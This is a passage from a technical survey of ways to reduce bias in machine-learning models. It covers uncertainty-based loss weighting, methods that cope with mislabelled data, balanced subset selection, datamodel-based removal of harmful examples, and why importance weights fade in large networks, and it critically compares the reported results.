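Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, turn this disagreement into a training weight. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over parameter settings instead of a single setting. To sample from it, they add random noise to gradient descent, so that the parameters keep moving between settings that fit the data. The learning rate follows a repeating cycle, with large steps to reach new settings and then small steps to collect samples. Training works as follows:

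1. Train for one cycle with equal weights.
2. In the last five epochs of the cycle, save the probability that each sampled network gives to each training example's label.
3. Calculate the spread σ of these probabilities for each example.
4. In the next cycle, multiply each example's loss by its weight, then update σ at the end of the cycle.

The weight is

$$w_i = (1+\sigma_i)^{\kappa}$$

where κ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. If four sampled networks give an example's label probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.3, and with κ at 5 the weight is 3.7. The formula for σ in their follow-up paper also divides by the square root of the number of samples, which would make σ 0.15 and the weight 2.0. A larger κ can make up for most of the difference.

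An example on which all the samples agree has a weight of 1, even if they all predict a label other than the one given. A mislabelled example therefore keeps its ordinary influence instead of gaining more. Stone and colleagues choose κ using the loss on validation data, so the method never needs group labels.

### What the weighting achieved

The main test used CIFAR-10S, a version of a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In five classes, 95% of the training images are grey and the rest are in colour. The proportions are reversed in the other five, so a network can use colour as a shortcut for predicting the class. The bias score measures how unevenly the model's predictions of each class are split between grey and colour test images. It is 0 for an even split and 0.5 if every prediction of a class comes from images of one kind.

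| Method | Uses colour labels | Bias score | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 0.074 | 88.5% | 13.1 |
| Bayesian network, unweighted | No | 0.060 | 88.1% | – |
| Bayesian network, weighted | No | 0.035 | 89.2% | 12.1 |
| Resampling | Yes | 0.066 | 89.1% | 12.6 |
| Domain-independent training | Yes | 0.004 | 92.9% | 1.1 |

The method roughly halved the bias score, although about a third of the reduction came from switching to a Bayesian network rather than from the weights. The equal opportunity gap between grey and colour images hardly changed. Domain-independent training, which learns separate class boundaries for grey and colour images and averages them, almost eliminated both the bias score and the gap.

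Images with the unusual colour for their class made up 5% of the data, 20% of the most uncertain tenth and less than 2% of the least uncertain tenth. Uncertainty was therefore related to the shortcut, but it was a poor way to find the unusual images, because the most uncertain tenth contained only 40% of them and most of the images in it had the usual colour.

Stone and colleagues also tested weighting on a small group without a shortcut, using a second dataset with 5% of the images in every class turned grey. They report that weighting cut the gap in true positive rates between colour and grey images from 1.8 to 0.6 points. However, the rates printed above those gaps give a gap of 0.5 points with the ordinary network (92.1% for colour and 91.6% for grey) and 0.6 with weighting (93.6% and 93.0%). Both sets of figures could be right if the reported gaps are averages of the absolute gaps within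 each class, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rates. Weighting raised the overall rates for both kinds of image by about 1.5 points but did not narrow the gap between them.

They also trained a face detector on celebrity photographs and tested it on a more diverse collection. The weighted network narrowed the gap in true positive rates for every subgroup. However, it trained for 120 epochs and the ordinary network for 30, so the weights may not explain all of the improvement. The training faces with the highest uncertainty included some with unusual lighting, unusual poses or objects blocking part of the face. Group labels for race or sex would not have identified these examples.

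Stone and colleagues neither claim nor prove that the method works in general. They note that membership of a disadvantaged group may no longer be associated with high uncertainty if the dataset contains extra examples from that group. Large weights can also make the network overfit the upweighted examples, which they think is why raising κ too far reduced performance. They did not add any wrong labels, so these results cannot show whether the method ignores mislabelled examples.

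### A less successful retest, and posterior sharpening

The same four researchers tested the weighting on three harder datasets a year later in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2023). They report accuracy on test images that lack the correlations found in the training data.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Uncertainty weighting | Posterior sharpening |
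|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST (handwritten digits) | 36.8% | 34.4% | 38.6% |
| COCO-on-Places (objects on backgrounds) | 35.6% | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| BAR (photographs of actions) | 51.3% | 52.1% | 53.9% |

Uncertainty weighting did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, and its lead on BAR was within the margin of error. Part of the problem was the Bayesian network itself, which reached only 33.0% on COCO-on-Places without weights. The weights raised this to 34.4%, but on BAR they lowered the network's score from 52.7% to 52.1%.

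Posterior sharpening, the new method, starts from the idea that the disagreement comes from how a network combines its features rather than from the features themselves. It freezes the features and adjusts only the classification layers of each sampled network, using two losses. One is the ordinary loss on the recorded label. The other penalises a sampled network for departing from the label that the samples favour on average:

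$$L_s = -\log p_j(\hat y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat y_i = \text{the label with the highest average probability}$$

Both losses use the weight (1 + σ)^κ. The second loss pulls a mislabelled example towards the samples' shared prediction, which may be the correct label. But if the samples share a shortcut, it pulls a minority example towards the wrong label. The tests did not distinguish between these cases.

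Sharpening also narrowed some gaps by lowering accuracy for the better-off group, the levelling down described earlier. On Biased MNIST, the accuracy gap linked to background texture was 43.7 points with ordinary training and 26.0 with sharpening. Minority accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while majority accuracy fell by 14.8.

### Choosing which examples to label

Uncertainty can also guide data collection. In active learning, a developer trains a model on a few labelled examples, then uses it to choose which examples annotators should label next. If the chosen examples come from a small group, the developer gains new information about that group, which reweighting cannot provide.

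Branchaud-Charron and colleagues tested this on computer-generated images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue. In one dataset, one colour was rare. In the other, each letter appeared mostly in one colour, so the network could use colour as a shortcut to identify the letter. After each round of training, they ran the network 20 times with random parts switched off and labelled the 50 images with the highest BALD score. The table shows the results after they had labelled 10% of the data.

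| How they chose images | Shortcut: accuracy gap (points) | Shortcut: accuracy | Rare colour: accuracy gap (points) | Rare colour: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7 | 87.2% | 4.7 | 88.5% |
| Equal numbers of each colour | 10.3 | 86.9% | 2.4 | 90.7% |
| BALD | 3.6 | 91.7% | 2.1 | 94.1% |

BALD narrowed the gap at least as much as balancing the colours did, without using the colour labels. Balancing hardly helped with the shortcut, probably because equal numbers of red and blue letters can still leave colour correlated with the letter. These results are averages of only three runs. The researchers also generated the images to exclude labelling errors, so every example that looked uncertain was worth learning from.

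### When networks are confident about rare examples

Uncertainty estimates tend to get worse when the data contain a shortcut, which is when a developer needs them most. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play*, trace this to feature collapse, in which a network keeps the features that predict the label in the training data and discards others. If the discarded features are the ones that distinguish a rare group, the network represents that group's members like ordinary examples and makes confident predictions for them.

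Their remedy, introspective training, gives the network a second task. Besides the label, it must predict whether an example belongs to an underrepresented group. It then has to keep features that separate the groups, even if they are useless for predicting the label. This requires knowing which training examples are underrepresented. Where group labels are missing, Introspective Self-Play estimates them by splitting a model's expected error into three parts:

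$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(y,f)\big]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(y,\tilde y)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde y,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\bar f,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here ỹ is the best possible prediction, f is a model trained on one random dataset, and f̄ is the average of such models. Loss-based methods use the whole error, while Introspective Self-Play is designed to remove the noise and leave the error that comes from the data and the model.

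It does this by training an ensemble of networks, each on part of the data, so that every example is in the training data of some networks but not others. The estimate is the average difference between the predictions of networks trained on the example and those of networks trained without it. The table shows invented probabilities for the recorded label.

| Example | Trained on it | Not trained on it | Error when not trained on it | Estimate |
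|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Minority | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Mislabelled, not memorised | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mislabelled, memorised | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The estimate separates minority examples from mislabelled ones only in the third row. Once the networks memorise a wrong label, that example looks even more like a minority example than real minority examples do. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues therefore assume that regularisation, such as early stopping, prevents this. If training stops too early, though, the networks will not have learned the minority examples and will show little difference on them either. The method needs a period in training when the networks fit rare examples but not mistakes, and they may start fitting both at around the same time.

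They tested the method on census incomes and online comments, labelling about half of the available training data over eight rounds. The tail groups were women or non-white people with high incomes in the census data, and combinations of identity and toxicity in the comments. None of the methods in the table used group labels in training.

| Method | Census: share of tail examples found | Census: worst-group accuracy | Comments: share of tail examples found | Comments: worst-group accuracy |
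|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 53.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.9% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.1% |
| Introspective Self-Play | 83.9% | 75.3% | 86.7% | 59.7% |

Introspective Self-Play found nearly the same number of tail examples as an ensemble version of Just Train Twice, but its final models were better. Each method also supplied the signal for upweighting examples in the final model, so the advantage probably came from choosing better examples to upweight, not to label. This fits the idea that removing noise from the error helps, although the researchers did not test it directly by adding wrong labels.

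### Methods tested with wrong labels

END, an earlier method in Jo and colleagues' comparison, provides a more direct test. It uses predictive uncertainty to find and oversample examples that are probably free of the shortcut. With 30% of labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.8%, only one point lower than with the original labels. On CelebA, it fell from 82.6% to 77.8%. Uncertainty can be a much safer signal than loss when labels are wrong. But END requires training the full model twice, needs group labels for validation, and does worse than the best methods with the original labels.

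Another early approach, DORO (2021), still used loss as the signal. It ignores the examples with the highest losses and upweights those just below them. This removes many mislabelled examples, but also any minority examples with equally high losses.

Three more recent methods avoid a fixed cut-off: *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), CreDRO, from *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026), and the optimal transport method of Jo and colleagues. They need different data, and their developers judged them by different measures.

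| Method | Extra data | Group labels | Main measure with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLAW | Held-out set, which may contain wrong labels | None | Average accuracy |
| CreDRO | None | None | Detection of unfamiliar images |
| Optimal transport | Validation set with correct labels | For the validation set | Worst-group accuracy |

LiLAW bases an example's weight on p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and m, the highest probability that it gives to any label:

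$$w = s(\alpha p - m) + s(m - \beta p) + \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta p - m)^2\Big), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The three terms are meant for easy, hard and moderate examples. After each training batch, the method adjusts α, β and δ to lower the weighted loss on a held-out batch. The weights vary only mildly. With α = 3, β = 1 and δ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 and m = 0.9 would have a weight of 2.0, and one with p = 0.05 and m = 0.9 would have 1.7.

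LiLAW raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, when half the labels were flipped. On one set of medical images, it raised accuracy from 31.8% to 52.2%. The first term also detected mislabelled examples with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. The second term also gave high scores to many difficult examples that were correctly labelled.

This weight cannot separate mislabelled examples from underrepresented ones. A mislabelled majority example and a minority example that the shortcut gets wrong can both have p at 0.05 and m at 0.9, and so get the same weight. Moturu and colleagues prove that correct and wrong labels lead to different weights, but they assume a network that has already learned the best possible predictions and so would not rely on an unreliable shortcut. On the Adult census data, the gap in true positive rates between women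 and men narrowed from 5.2 to 2.5 points. For American Indians, a test group of only 94 people, the rate went from 2.9 points above that of white people to 11.4 points below it.

CreDRO estimates uncertainty by training several networks, each on a different share of the highest-loss examples in every batch. With five networks, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. Where the networks disagree, the prediction depends on how much the training emphasised high-loss examples.

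Wang and colleagues argue that mislabelled examples do little harm because their losses are erratic, while minority examples have high losses throughout training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, then used the networks' uncertainty to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. CreDRO's area under the ROC curve was 88.9 out of 100, compared with 83.8 for a version that picked the examples at random and 96.6 for CreDRO with correct labels. The networks therefore learned something useful from high-loss examples despite the wrong labels. But the test did not measure accuracy for any minority group, and the collapse of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds suggests that stable losses are not enough to protect such a group.

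### Comparing examples with a trusted reference set

The optimal transport method does not use the loss or uncertainty of the model in training. Jo and colleagues take validation images from the small groups as a reference and ask how well each training image matches them. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of examples into another, where moving an example costs more the further it has to go. The method works in four steps:

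1. Convert all images to features using a network pretrained on other data, so that wrong labels in the training set cannot affect the features.
2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to transport the training images to the reference images.
3. For each training image, calculate a score f that measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more.
4. Give each image a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ sets how much the weights vary.

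With τ at 0.5, an image with a score of 0.2 has 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 1.2. The method compares a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" with real waterbirds on land. The background matches but the bird does not, so the image gets a high score and a low weight. A waterbird on water also gets a low weight, because its background does not match. On the original Waterbirds data, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 1.9 for waterbirds on water.

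The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Nearest-neighbour correction is an earlier method that changes a label if similar examples have a different one, then retrains the network's last layer.

| Method | Original labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour correction | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
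| Optimal transport | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Group DRO had group labels for every training example and still lost 38 points, so knowing the groups does not protect a method that weights by loss. On CelebA with 30% of labels flipped, optimal transport scored 78.2% and END 77.8%. The END figures come from its own paper, so small differences mean little.

Label errors can also concentrate in the small groups, as with the systematic label bias discussed earlier. When Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in only the two small Waterbirds groups, nearest-neighbour correction fell to 7.5%, because most of an example's neighbours in its own group were now mislabelled too. Optimal transport reached 78.3%.

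The result depends on the reference set, but that set can be small. Cutting it from 599 images to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%. Flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered accuracy to 82.5%. Using the whole validation set without group labels gave 89.3%, though that set's even split of backgrounds probably helped. The method cannot correct for a group that is missing from the reference set.

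On CivilComments, the advantage disappeared. With 30% of labels flipped, optimal transport reached 63.1%, nearest-neighbour correction 62.9%, and automatic feature reweighting, a loss-based method, 63.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of toxic comments for every identity, a problem that balancing the two classes already addresses.

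## When does selecting a balanced subset work better than weighting?

Subsetting discards many examples, which is a possible reason to prefer weighting. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) reports worst-group accuracy for both methods, with groups defined by label and attribute.

| Dataset | ERM | Subsetting | Group weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 45.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
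| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 81.2% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% |

Subsetting was clearly better than weighting on Waterbirds and clearly worse on CelebA age, where the task is to tell young people from old and sex is the shortcut. The share of data discarded does not explain this, since balancing the groups discards more of Waterbirds (leaving 224 of 4,795 images) than of the age data (leaving 20,000 of 50,000).

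### Why discarding data can help

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit for linear classifiers that fit every training example. Training tends to move their boundary as far as possible from the closest examples on each side. With a single feature, this puts the boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two classes.

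Suppose the majority class is centred at −μ and the minority class at μ, and both have the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread. Write M_n for how far the most extreme of n examples lies from its centre, in the direction of the other class. The boundary is then at

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-\mu + M_p) + (\mu - M_m)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_p - M_m)$$

where p and m are the numbers of majority and minority examples. The best boundary for the worse-off class is at 0, but a larger sample contains more extreme examples. Among 10,000 Gaussian examples, the most extreme is typically 3.85 standard deviations from the centre, and among 100 it is 2.51. The boundary therefore moves 0.67 towards the minority. If μ is 4, the minority's error rate on new examples is about 14 times what it would be with the boundary at 0. Discarding 9,900 majority examples brings the boundary back to about 0. Weights would not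 move it, because it depends only on the closest examples.

Discarding data does not help if the feature has hard limits. With a uniform distribution, the most extreme of 100 examples is almost as far out as the most extreme of 10,000, so discarding data hardly moves the boundary and can even make it slightly less accurate.

When the data contain a spurious correlation, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. The majority groups' extreme examples alone determine the boundary if they reach far enough past those of the minority groups, so the classifier uses the shortcut as if the minority groups were absent. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, for large samples, this happens when the difference in reach exceeds the distance between the two attribute values, such as land and water, by a small margin.

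They also refitted the final layer of trained networks on balanced subsets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA but rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds, probably because its test set is split evenly between backgrounds. The main features in both networks had tails, as the theory requires, but this does not prove that the tails caused the improvement.

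### When a balanced subset does worse

A balanced subset can do worse than a random one of the same size. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained networks on 40% of each of ten datasets, choosing the examples either at random or in numbers as equal across groups as the data allowed. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy on seven datasets, by 5 to 34 points, but lowered it on the other three, which included both text datasets. It fell from 77.4% to 72.0% on CivilComments and from 60.5% to 57.6% on MultiNLI. In tests by Sagawa and colleagues, inverse-frequency weighting, which keeps all the data, also did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI, so the drop on that dataset may come from balancing rather than from discarding data.

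Which examples are kept also matters. Dharmasiri and colleagues scored each example's difficulty by the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct label, which is high for the same examples as loss. In a dataset of cars with misleading objects nearby, they divided how often an object appeared with one kind of car by how often it appeared overall. This ratio was 1.92 in a random tenth of the data, 1.54 in the hardest tenth and 2.0 in the easiest. Choosing hard examples therefore weakens the link between object and car without using group labels.

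But weakening the shortcut did not always improve the model. With subsets of 40% of the data, choosing the hardest examples instead of random ones raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 58.2% to 74.6% but lowered it on CelebA from 58.9% to 38.3%. The method also failed when the subsets were very small. When Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the groups first and then took the hardest examples from each, the models did no better than with random examples from each group, and often worse. The hardest examples include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, which can dominate a small subset. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in some of the smallest subsets.

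### Balancing the contexts of one class

Balancing is harder when each image has many labels. A photograph of a cup may also show a person, a table and a sink, so removing the photograph changes the counts for those three as well. In *Does Data Repair Lead to Fair Models?*, Agarwal, Muku and colleagues (2021) handle this by curating data for one "protected class" at a time, which can be an object or a social group. They aim to detect that class equally well whatever else is in the picture.

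Their method starts with a co-occurrence matrix, which has a row for each image of the protected class and a column for each other class. An entry is 1 if the image contains that class and 0 if it does not. Adding up the rows of the selected images gives a count for each class. The coefficient of variation c_v is the standard deviation σ of these counts divided by their mean μ:

$$c_v = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

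It is 0 when every class appears equally often. Suppose there are five images of cups:

| Image | Person | Table | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

For all five images, c_v is 0.27. Checking every subset would take too long in a large dataset, so Agarwal and colleagues use a greedy method, which repeatedly adds whichever image gives the lowest c_v. If it starts with image 1, c_v is 0.71. Adding image 2 would leave c_v unchanged, image 3 would raise it to 0.82, and image 4 or 5 would lower it to 0.35. The method adds image 4 and then image 5, which brings every count to 2 and c_v to 0. A fourth image would raise c_v to at least 0.18, because there are no more sinks.

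### The cup experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 8,459 training images of cups from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. People appeared in 57% of the training images and sinks in 13%. The test set had 360 images. Their disparity score measures how much the detection rate for cups varies with the other objects present, and 0 means no variation. They measured detection accuracy with mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100.

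| Share of data | Random: disparity | Random: mAP | Balanced: disparity | Balanced: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.101 | 26.4 | 0.086 | 29.2 |
| 20% | 0.099 | 32.6 | 0.083 | 34.1 |
| 30% | 0.103 | 35.2 | 0.079 | 37.5 |
| 40% | 0.102 | 37.6 | 0.077 | 39.2 |
| 50% | 0.098 | 38.8 | 0.093 | 40.3 |
| 100% | 0.105 | 47.8 | – | – |

The balanced subsets were more accurate only than other subsets of the same size. At 40% of the data, balancing cut the disparity score from 0.105 to 0.077, but accuracy was 39.2, compared with 47.8 with all the data. Beyond 40%, almost no images with sinks were left to add, so the balance got worse and the disparity rose.

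In tests on cups from a different collection, detectors trained on balanced subsets beat those trained on random ones by 0.7 to 3.9 points at subset sizes of 20% and above, but did 9.4 points worse at 10%. A detector trained on a small balanced subset can therefore generalise poorly even if it does well on test images from the original source.

### Choosing images before anyone labels them

Collecting images can be cheap compared with labelling them, so the method also has an active-learning version, which fills in the co-occurrence matrix with a model's predictions instead of the true labels. An object counts as present if it is the model's top prediction for at least one region of the image. The model makes new predictions after each round of labelling.

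Agarwal and colleagues call this unsupervised because the labels are missing during selection, but the model still trains on human labels. The pool also consisted of images of cups, so the method did not have to find the protected class.

They began with a random tenth of the images and added another tenth each round. At 20% of the data, c_v was 0.22, compared with 0.0008 when the true labels were available. The disparity score was 0.083, against 0.110 for random selection, and mAP was 31.1, against 27.8. By 50%, the disparity score had risen to 0.098, close to the 0.105 for all the data, so the advantage came mostly in the early rounds. Unlike the uncertainty-based selection described earlier, this method selects images only by the balance of predicted classes.

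### A comparison with a weighted loss

Agarwal and colleagues also compared their method with weighting on the task of labeling objects in COCO images. They focused on 20 pairs, such as skateboards and people, in which one object rarely appears without the other. The weighting method multiplied the loss by 10 for images that showed that object without its usual companion. Their method selected 31,000 of the 80,000 images to balance those with and without the companion.

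| Training | mAP, object alone | mAP, object with its companion |
|---|---|---|
| All images, ordinary loss | 80 | 91 |
| All images, weighted loss | 83 | 90.5 |
| Balanced subset | 84.5 | 93.5 |

The subset did better in both situations, with less than half the data. But the comparison used only one weight, and another might have done better. The subset was also about nine times the size of the 40% subset in the cup experiment, which may be why discarding data did not reduce accuracy here.

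### Whether balanced data are enough

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about gender. They trained a second network to predict from an object classifier's output whether an image showed a man or a woman. Some success is unavoidable because the correct labels are also correlated with gender. In COCO, for example, people with skis are more often men. They therefore subtracted the success rate of a network given the correct labels, with enough random errors added to make them no more accurate than the classifier, and called the difference bias amplification.

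Balancing the numbers of men and women for each object left bias amplification almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are the reason. Even if equal numbers of men and women are shown cooking, many of the cooking images may include children. If children appear with women more often across the whole dataset, a model that associates children with cooking will predict "cooking" too often for women.

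Their own remedy was adversarial training, which penalises the classifier when another network can predict gender from the classifier's internal features. Agarwal and colleagues disputed that balancing fails. Their selection method balances men and women for each object and also spreads each gender's images more evenly across 79 objects. Balancing each object alone could leave 100 men and 100 women on skis but only ten of each holding forks, so both genders would still appear mostly with skis.

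| Training data | Method | Bias amplification (points) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | Ordinary | 9.9 | 58.2 |
| All images | Adversarial | 4.6 | 56.4 |
| Men and women balanced for each object | Ordinary | 10.4 | 48.2 |
| Men and women balanced for each object | Adversarial | 2.5 | 43.7 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' subset | Ordinary | 2.3 | 48.9 |

The result shows that balancing can reduce bias amplification if it also covers the contexts in which each gender appears. However, Agarwal and colleagues compared their subset only with adversarial training on the smaller balanced dataset. Adversarial training on all the images amplified bias more than their subset did, but its mAP was 7.5 points higher. Three other networks trained on their subset still amplified bias by 3.5 to 8.3 points, so selection did not eliminate the problem Wang and colleagues identified. Neither experiment tested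 whether unlabelled features such as children caused the amplification.

### Removing only the harmful examples

Balancing removes majority examples at random, including harmless ones. Jain and colleagues instead estimate how each training example affects each group and remove those that do harm. Their method, D3M, uses datamodels, which predict a model's output on a given example from the set of examples it trained on. It works as follows:

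1. Estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct label of each validation example.
2. Average these effects within each validation group, giving τ(g)_i for training example i and group g.
3. Combine the groups into one score, with more weight on those where the model's loss ℓ_g is higher:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

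4. Remove every training example with a negative score and retrain.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.3, which give them weights of 0.77 and 0.23. A training example with an effect of −0.02 on the first group and +0.03 on the second has a score of about −0.008. The method therefore removes it, even though it helps the second group more than it hurts the first.

On CelebA age, this removed about 10,000 images, compared with 30,000 for balancing. Worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, the same as with group weighting and 7.1 points higher than with subsetting. Many of the lowest-scoring images were mislabelled, so the method, unlike random subsetting, can improve the labels as well as the balance.

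| Method | Group labels | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| D3M | Validation only | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

Auto-D3M creates its own validation groups by separating examples that depend on different parts of the training data. But on MultiNLI, the researchers inspected the possible splits and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation, so this result relied on knowing the shortcut.

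D3M matched or beat subsetting and group weighting on all four datasets. Its lead over Group DRO on Waterbirds is less convincing, because Sagawa and colleagues had achieved 91.4% with Group DRO on that dataset. D3M also takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues trained 100 models, each on half the data, to estimate the effects, whereas balancing only requires counting the examples in each group.

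### Adding examples that reduce a disparity

The same idea can guide which new examples to label. Pang, Wang and colleagues, in *Fairness Without Harm*, estimate how one training step on a new example z′ would change a disparity measured on validation data. If φ is a smooth measure of the disparity, ℓ the training loss and η the learning rate, the change is approximately

$$-\eta \sum_{n} \big\langle \nabla \ell(z'),\; \nabla \phi(z_n) \big\rangle$$

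where the sum runs over the validation examples z_n. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step reduces both the loss on the new example and the disparity. Only φ depends on group membership, so only the validation examples need group labels. A second formula, with the validation loss in place of φ, estimates the effect on accuracy.

The method predicts each new example's label and keeps only examples that should not worsen either measure. Annotators then label the ones with the largest expected reduction in disparity, and the method repeats the check with the true labels. It also rejects a retrained model if validation accuracy falls too far. This protects average accuracy, but accuracy could still fall for one group while it rises for another.

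On CelebA, Pang and colleagues started with labels for 2% of the training images. Their method usually produced a smaller disparity than random or uncertainty-based selection at similar accuracy. But in a test on predicting smiles, cutting the validation set to a fifth of its size, or about 400 images, widened the gap in positive prediction rates between men and women from 8.4 to 11.7 points, while accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.2%.

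Validation data cannot correct a bias in the labels if their own labels share it. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the model in training with a zero-shot predictor, a pretrained model that has not trained on the biased labels. In its basic form, the method selects examples with a high loss under the model in training but a low loss under the predictor. An example with losses of 2.3 and 0.3 is probably correctly labeled but not yet learned, while one with a loss of 2.3 under both is probably mislabeled. Because the predictor may be biased too, the method adds a correction that compares predictions with labels from the other group. It then resamples the selected examples in the same way as Kamiran and Calders.

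### Small sets with weights

Selection and weighting can also work together. A coreset is a small set of examples, often weighted, that stands in for a much larger dataset. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, in *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, create synthetic examples and weights that stay as close as possible to the original data, measured by the cost of optimal transport. At the same time, they require the share of each outcome y in each group d to stay near a target share p_T(y):

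$$\left|\frac{p(y \mid d)}{p_T(y)} - 1\right| \le \epsilon$$

If the target hiring rate is 40% and ε is 0.1, each group's weighted hiring rate must be between 36% and 44%. The method first matches the original examples to the synthetic ones within these limits, then moves each synthetic example to the centre of the original examples matched to it, and repeats both steps.

Xiong and colleagues tested coresets with 5% to 20% of the original number of examples on three datasets, and with 0.5% to 2% on the larger Adult dataset. Their coresets gave an equal or better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than other ways of shrinking the data, including random subsets and clustering. This advantage is most useful when a model can take only a few examples. With a coreset of 16 examples from the Adult data in its prompt, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a 27-point gap in positive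 predictions between men and women, compared with 33 points with ordinary balanced examples and 42 points with none. But its accuracy was only 65.2% with the coreset, compared with 74.4% with the balanced examples and 76.5% with none.

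## Why can weights lose their effect in large networks?

The trade-off that made weights matter in the choice between models A and B disappears when a network can fit every training example. The weights can then affect only how training reaches a perfect fit and which one it reaches.

### Weights that fade during training

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other, and trained with each for 1,000 epochs from nine random starting points. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. This effect then faded, and for most weightings the final results looked the same as without weighting.

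Individual predictions also became similar. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure uses a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, while the second uses single networks.

Even when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, the network fitted them all and the weights still had little effect. Discarding some of the images in one class, however, had a lasting effect. The network then favoured the other class, and reducing the larger class's weight by the same factor did not correct this.

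BERT, a language model from 2018, behaved the same way when deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so they stop while the weights still matter. This may be why weights often seemed to work in earlier research.

### How a weight shifts the margin

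For two classes, write the label y as 1 or −1 and let the sign of a score f(x) be the model's prediction. The margin m = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and grows with the model's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Multiplying this by a weight w is equivalent to shifting the margin:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

For a weight of 100, the shift is ln 100, or 4.6, so an upweighted example needs a margin of 9.6 to have the same loss as an ordinary example with a margin of 5.

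Suppose the training set has only two examples on a line, a majority example at −1 and a minority example at 1 with a weight of 100. The model's score is ax + b, so its boundary is at −b/a. If a and b start at 0, gradient descent raises both examples' margins, and the minority example's margin soon settles at 4.6 above the majority example's.

| Majority margin | Minority margin | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
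| 5 | 9.6 | −0.32 |
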